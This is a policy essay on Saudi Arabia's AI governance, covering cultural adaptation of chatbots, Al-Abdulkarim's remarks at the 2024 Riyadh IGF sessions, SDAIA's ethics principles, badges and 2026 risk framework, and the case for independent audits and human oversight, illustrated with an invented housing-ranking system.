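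A similar point applies to the models themselves. Leading systems learn mostly from English and other Western languages and tend to reflect Western assumptions, as Darwish (2025) points out in *Why We Need Arabic Language Models*. Darwish has a stake in the argument because he works on Fanar, a Qatari project to build Arabic models, but the point is hard to dispute. Even if nobody has adjusted a chatbot for Saudi users, its answers will still reflect some view of fathers and daughters.

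This reply identifies a problem better than it solves it. A standard that originated in one culture can still be right in another, just as algebra is useful outside Iraq despite its history in Baghdad. Abulaban and Belabes are most persuasive about harms that a focus on individuals misses. For example, if a man lets a company analyse his DNA, the results may reveal a disease risk in his sisters, who never agreed to the analysis. A standard that considered the family would identify this harm without taking away anyone's rights.

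The case for considering families does not justify letting the family's wishes override the daughter's. Article 10 also commits the state to the welfare of all the family's members and to conditions in which they can develop their talents. Abulaban and Belabes count autonomy among the values they want to protect.

### Both demands in the UNESCO Recommendation

In the UNESCO Recommendation's passage on fairness, governments pledge to promote access to AI with locally relevant content and respect for multilingualism and cultural diversity. Its chapter on culture encourages them to examine how translation tools and voice assistants affect human language, including the possible loss of local dialects. Human rights law does not prevent a chatbot from speaking good Moroccan Arabic or describing a Saudi wedding correctly.

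The Recommendation gives rights priority over local values where the two might conflict. It calls for respect for diversity "consistent with international law, including human rights law". If its principles conflict with each other, people have to weigh them in context while still respecting human rights. It also opposes restrictions on people's beliefs and lifestyle choices, which protects dissenters within a culture as well as the majority.

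A chatbot could meet both demands in most of its conversation with the woman in Riyadh. It could answer in her dialect, explain the guardian's role without contempt, and suggest that a trusted relative speak to her father. It would also have to tell her about the court. If she asked about religion, it could explain where the schools of law differ. Adapting to her culture would change how the chatbot speaks and what it knows, but it would still tell her about her legal options.

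It is harder to say whether the guardianship rule itself violates her rights. The UN committee that monitors the women's convention has called on Saudi Arabia to abolish male guardianship, but the Kingdom has kept a guardian's role in marriage. The Recommendation is not binding, and its final provisions leave states' existing rights and obligations under international law unchanged, so it does not remove the Saudi reservation. A chatbot can describe this disagreement accurately, but a developer who wants it to take a side will have to justify that choice on grounds other than the Recommendation.

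## Accountability, human oversight and putting principles into practice

Someone has to judge whether a developer's reasons are good enough, and Al-Abdulkarim thinks too few people can. In the high-level session of 16 December 2024, she said that countries need to build capacity "cross domains" and that the task is "not only about technical" skills, according to the Digital Watch transcript. She was largely agreeing with Li, who had just argued that training should also cover ethics and regulation. She has also complained of a worldwide shortage of technical experts in transparency and explainability. The two points are compatible, since a country can lack both engineers and people who can tell them what the law requires.

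### What each group would need to learn

She did not set out a curriculum, but an invented example shows what one might contain. Suppose a housing ministry buys an AI system that ranks families applying for subsidised homes.

Legislators would need to understand that the choice between accepting false claims and turning away honest families is a political one, but they would not need to know how to train the model. The officials who buy the system would have to learn how to test it on past Saudi applications and which documents to demand from the seller. Caseworkers would need to recognise a bad ranking and know how to overrule it. Engineers would have to learn which grounds for refusal the law accepts and build tools that report the grounds the model actually used. The families would mainly need to know how to appeal.

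Saudi Arabia has put most of its visible effort into technical training. Alghamdi told the session about a national framework for AI courses, with eight levels from elementary school to the doctorate, and another that describes AI jobs for personnel departments. Al-Abdulkarim praised both. In 2026 SDAIA opened registration for professional badges for AI engineers and data scientists, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Opens Registration for AI Professional Badges* (2026). The badges reward people who can build models and algorithms, so they may ease the general shortage, but explainability is a narrower skill.

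Legislators are harder to train. At the parliamentary session of 17 December, a Romanian senator with a doctorate in mathematics said most of the know-how lies outside parliament. According to the IGF captions, Al-Abdulkarim asked Siddiqui's firm, EY, to work with parliamentarians on AI tools that summarise legislation and find gaps in it. That would be useful, but EY also advises companies that adopt AI. Legislators who learn about AI mainly from firms that sell it or advise on it may not learn which questions those firms would rather avoid.

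### One AI act or many amended laws

Al-Abdulkarim began the parliamentary session by asking the companies whether they favoured "soft self-regulations" and whether they were among the firms that keep coming to parliaments to ask for regulation. When Bartoletti later said that many companies tell governments it is up to governments to act, Al-Abdulkarim replied, "This is it all the time, right?" She seems a little weary of hearing it, though tone is hard to judge from captions.

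Bartoletti advised parliaments not to rush into new AI laws, because laws on privacy, consumers, discrimination and liability already apply to AI. In reply, Al-Abdulkarim compared three approaches: the European Union had passed a single AI act; China had started with separate laws and was, she said, trying to merge them into one; and Canada, she thought, was amending existing laws. She wondered whether a single act was "the end journey" of several laws, but said she did not know, and she did not answer the question later in the session. Her Canadian example was doubtful, since Canada's parliament was then considering a separate AI act within a larger privacy bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

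In the housing ministry's case, under amended laws, the data protection regulator could deal with misuse of a family's records and the courts could deal with an unlawful refusal, using powers they already have. But perhaps nobody would be responsible for testing the system before its launch. A single act can give one body that job, though it may take years to pass. An Egyptian parliamentarian at the session warned that changing an act is slow while the technology moves extremely fast, and Al-Abdulkarim had seen the same with the Saudi data protection law.

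Al-Abdulkarim asked Ammari whether regulation should be based on principles or risk, but Saudi Arabia had already combined the two. SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), the national AI ethics principles, sets out seven principles and four levels of risk. Spam filters and similar systems face no restrictions, although SDAIA recommends that they follow the principles. Systems with limited risk must follow them. Systems that pose a high risk to basic human rights must also undergo conformity assessments, which are checks against set requirements. SDAIA does not permit systems with unacceptable risk, such as those that exploit children. The housing system would probably count as high-risk, and its assessors would still need the principles to decide what to look for.

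### Flexible rules and imported risks

Al-Abdulkarim's support for flexible rules is clearer than her view on a single AI act. On 16 December she spoke of "how much we need flexible regulations" and called for support for the EU's AI Act, "as it's now used as a sandbox". A sandbox is a supervised trial of a technology or a rule. The Act itself is binding law, though it requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI developers. She may have meant that other countries can watch how the Act works and adjust their own rules. Seghrouchni had told the panel that the Act "stopped" when ChatGPT appeared, but it had entered into force four months before the session.

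Flexibility carries a risk that she did not discuss. If the housing ministry tested its ranking system on real families in a sandbox, some might lose a home because of an error the trial was meant to find. The trial's rules would need to set an end date and a way to return those families to the queue. Testing the system on old applications would avoid this problem but reveal less about how caseworkers behave when using it.

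Bartoletti had told the parliamentarians to start by defining the risks they wanted to guard against. Al-Abdulkarim answered that a country which imports technology must also consider "the risks that I didn't choose". Her objection is fair. If a foreign company trained the housing system on small households, the system might misjudge a Saudi family in which three generations live together, and no Saudi law could change how it had already been trained.

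But a buyer can refuse a system if the seller won't provide its documentation. SDAIA's principles require an organisation to make sure, before buying a system from outside, that it can obtain and trace all the documentation. This protects the housing ministry only if the seller needs its business. A small country that wants a popular foreign model may have to accept whatever documents the company chooses to publish.

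### Audits, human oversight and liability

An audit systematically checks an AI system or its owner against stated requirements, and either insiders or outsiders can carry it out. At the two Riyadh sessions, Al-Abdulkarim did not specify who should audit AI systems, when they should do so, or what power they should have to stop a system. She also did not discuss who should pay when a system causes harm.

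Al-Abdulkarim wanted parliamentarians to know whether private companies follow a governance framework and whether they need to improve it, though she presented this as Bartoletti's recommendation. When Bartoletti called for research into how to keep monitoring algorithms, she said "Exactly." She also told Alghamdi that Saudi Arabia needs to keep monitoring its progress and revise its guidelines accordingly. These remarks support continued checks after launch, but leave open whether that means a yearly form or an inspector with the power to switch a system off.

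Al-Abdulkarim came closest to discussing human oversight when she replied to Li, who had said that AI can help policymakers make the right judgement when they allocate resources after a disaster. She recast this as "when do we need AI to move and take actions" in urgent situations, and said countries should prepare for it now. Her wording has the AI acting, whereas Li had described it helping people decide. She was speaking off the cuff and ended the session by calling for a "human-centric digital future", so it would be unfair to read her as wanting machines in charge. But she did not address whether AI should advise or act, which rules on human oversight have to settle.

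SDAIA's documents go further than Al-Abdulkarim did. The 2023 principles call for systems whose decisions authorised users can monitor and interrupt. They also require each organisation to appoint people to four roles, including an assessor who audits its AI systems and reports on them. SDAIA's *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), a guide for executives, recommends a way to appeal, named people to investigate complaints, and procedures to compensate users harmed by wrong decisions. It acknowledges that victims may find it hard to claim compensation through the legal system. If the ministry followed these recommendations, they would give a family wrongly refused a home more practical help than anything she said in Riyadh.

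Caseworkers may have a clear right to overrule the system but too little time to use it. A caseworker who has to approve 200 rankings in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to click "accept" but not to read a family's file. If a caseworker never overrules the system, it may be excellent, or the caseworker may have stopped checking its rankings. An auditor should therefore check how much time caseworkers have, how often they overrule the system, and whether they were right to do so.

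Saudi interest in the subject has grown since Al-Abdulkarim's sessions. Hussain (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, asked how much decision-making authority machines should have as AI spreads through transport and logistics. *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* (Obaid, 2026) reports that the Kingdom called for continued human oversight at the UN in November 2026. This is the government's position and cannot be credited to Al-Abdulkarim.

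### How an organisation earns a badge

Alghamdi described the badges on stage in Riyadh. Organisations register on a platform, complete surveys, and receive badges according to how fully they have put the ethics principles into practice. He said SDAIA had given badges to 20 public and private bodies two months earlier. Al-Abdulkarim congratulated him on the "incentives" without asking how anyone verified the survey answers.

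Organisations answer 81 survey questions on the seven principles, using a scale from 1 to 5, according to El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024), an article with a promotional tone. The tool then produces a report on their strengths and weaknesses, and they can repeat the assessment as often as they like. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA announces accreditation for AI service providers* lists the five badge levels: Conscious, Adoptive, Committed, Reliable and Pioneer. The most committed organisations may also receive a one-year accreditation certificate. SDAIA gave certificates to 40 organisations at one meeting in Riyadh, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SDAIA's Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates to Over 40 Entities*.

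It is unclear how much outside checking this involves. SDAIA is independent of the private companies that apply, and Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia* describes an assessment through SDAIA's platform. That could mean that officials inspect the system or only that they read the applicant's answers. The 2023 principles let organisations submit the results of internal or external assessments, so an external one is optional. Registration is also voluntary, and organisations with something to hide are less likely to register.

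Suppose the housing ministry gives itself 4 out of 5 for human oversight because its rules allow caseworkers to overrule the system. The score could be honest even if no caseworker had ever overruled it. The survey would still help the ministry if the question prompted someone to count how often caseworkers do. But a family that sees a badge on the ministry's website would probably assume that someone had already checked this.

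SDAIA's badges for individuals are held to a higher standard than those for organisations, because an independent scientific committee of researchers, academics and experts supervises their three-level assessment. A similar committee for organisations, with the right to examine their systems, would make their badges much more credible.

The AI offices are also hard to assess because it is unclear how many there were. Alghamdi said 25 and Al-Abdulkarim said 225, and no official count has turned up to settle the matter. His figure is safer because he runs the agency responsible. Hers may have come from a different programme. SDAIA's guide for executives put the number of data management offices at 210 in April 2024, and someone who remembered a slightly later total could easily have confused the two kinds of office. Alghamdi said that the AI offices would balance innovation and regulation within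 their own organisations, so the same staff may have to promote a system and object to it.

### The move towards compulsory audits in 2026

SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risk in April 2026. It asks organisations to describe a system, identify its risks, score them, treat them, and keep monitoring the results, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. Organisations must state how much the system does alone and where a person must check it. Each safeguard needs an owner and a deadline, which makes it easier to see who failed. An organisation can transfer some risk to a supplier by contract, but it keeps its own governance duties.

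A weakness of the framework's scoring is that it can give a small chance of catastrophe the same rating as a far less serious risk. Users rate likelihood and impact on four levels each and multiply the two for a score from 1 to 16. A catastrophic impact, such as the loss of basic rights, counts as 4. If its yearly likelihood is below 1 per cent, that counts as 1, and the total of 4 falls in the "medium" band. The framework's worked example is a language model that helps civil servants draft internal reports, with a person reviewing every output. All eight of its risks are also medium, so a manager who looked only at the colours would not see the difference.

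Small risks also add up. If 100 government bodies each ran a system with a 0.9 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 60 per cent, even though each body could correctly record its own risk as medium. Someone has to add up the risks across government, and SDAIA is the obvious candidate.

The framework is a flexible guide, but SDAIA has also proposed firmer rules. On 3 April 2026 it opened a one-month consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy for government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. Access Partnership's summary says the draft would require registration of certain AI applications and audits of high-risk systems, and create a sandbox for testing and certification.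 The consultation closed on 3 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Responsible AI Policy* records no further step since then.

If SDAIA adopts the draft, it will fill part of the gap that Al-Abdulkarim left on audits. The value of the audits will depend largely on who may carry them out and who sees the results. An audit by a firm that the housing ministry chooses, pays and can silence would be worth little more than the survey.

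### Praise from an appointed legislator

In one of her questions to Alghamdi, Al-Abdulkarim said that "we are in Saudi Arabia doing our best" to provide safeguards without limiting AI's potential, and asked him how "we" were doing it. After he listed his agency's programmes, she called them "a clear example" of balance between innovation and regulation. As chair, she was not scrutinising the programmes, because she praised the work before asking about it. The king appointed her, her chamber only advises, and she may have helped shape the policy she was praising.

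The bodies that might check SDAIA from outside also have ties to it. SDAIA leads the national AI strategy, promotes adoption and is mainly responsible for oversight, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Its National AI Index scores government bodies on their readiness to adopt AI, according to Joseph's *Saudi SDAIA unveils National AI Index to advance AI readiness*. A ministry that rejects a doubtful system may therefore comply with one SDAIA programme but look slow to adopt AI under another. Riyadh's International Center for AI Research and Ethics could offer a second opinion, but its director previously led development of the ethics principles at SDAIA, according to his OECD profile, *Abdulrahman Habib*.

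An older case shows why outside criticism matters. In 2019 Human Rights Watch criticised Absher, a Saudi government app through which male guardians could permit or forbid women's travel abroad. Absher was not an AI system, so it is only indirect evidence about state AI. The app worked as its designers intended, and the objection was to the guardianship rules it enforced, so checks for accuracy and security would have found nothing wrong. Later that year the government allowed women over 21 to travel without a guardian's permission.

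Saudi institutions can reply that international bodies have examined their work. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics* notes that UNESCO has recognised the Riyadh centre as one of its affiliated centres, and Alghamdi said that Saudi Arabia was among ten countries to complete UNESCO's ethical AI readiness assessment. UNESCO also held its global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026. This recognition carries some weight, since UNESCO has its own reputation to protect. But the readiness assessment covers a country's laws and institutions, so it would not show whether a particular ministry wrongly refuses families a home.

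A better defence of Al-Abdulkarim is that a conference is a poor place for scrutiny and an insider can achieve more in committee. She understands the technology better than most legislators, and the Shura Council can question officials about their annual reports. She could ask SDAIA how many applicants it has refused a badge, how many badges it has withdrawn, and how often its staff have examined a system itself rather than a questionnaire. The answers would be more useful if the council published them.
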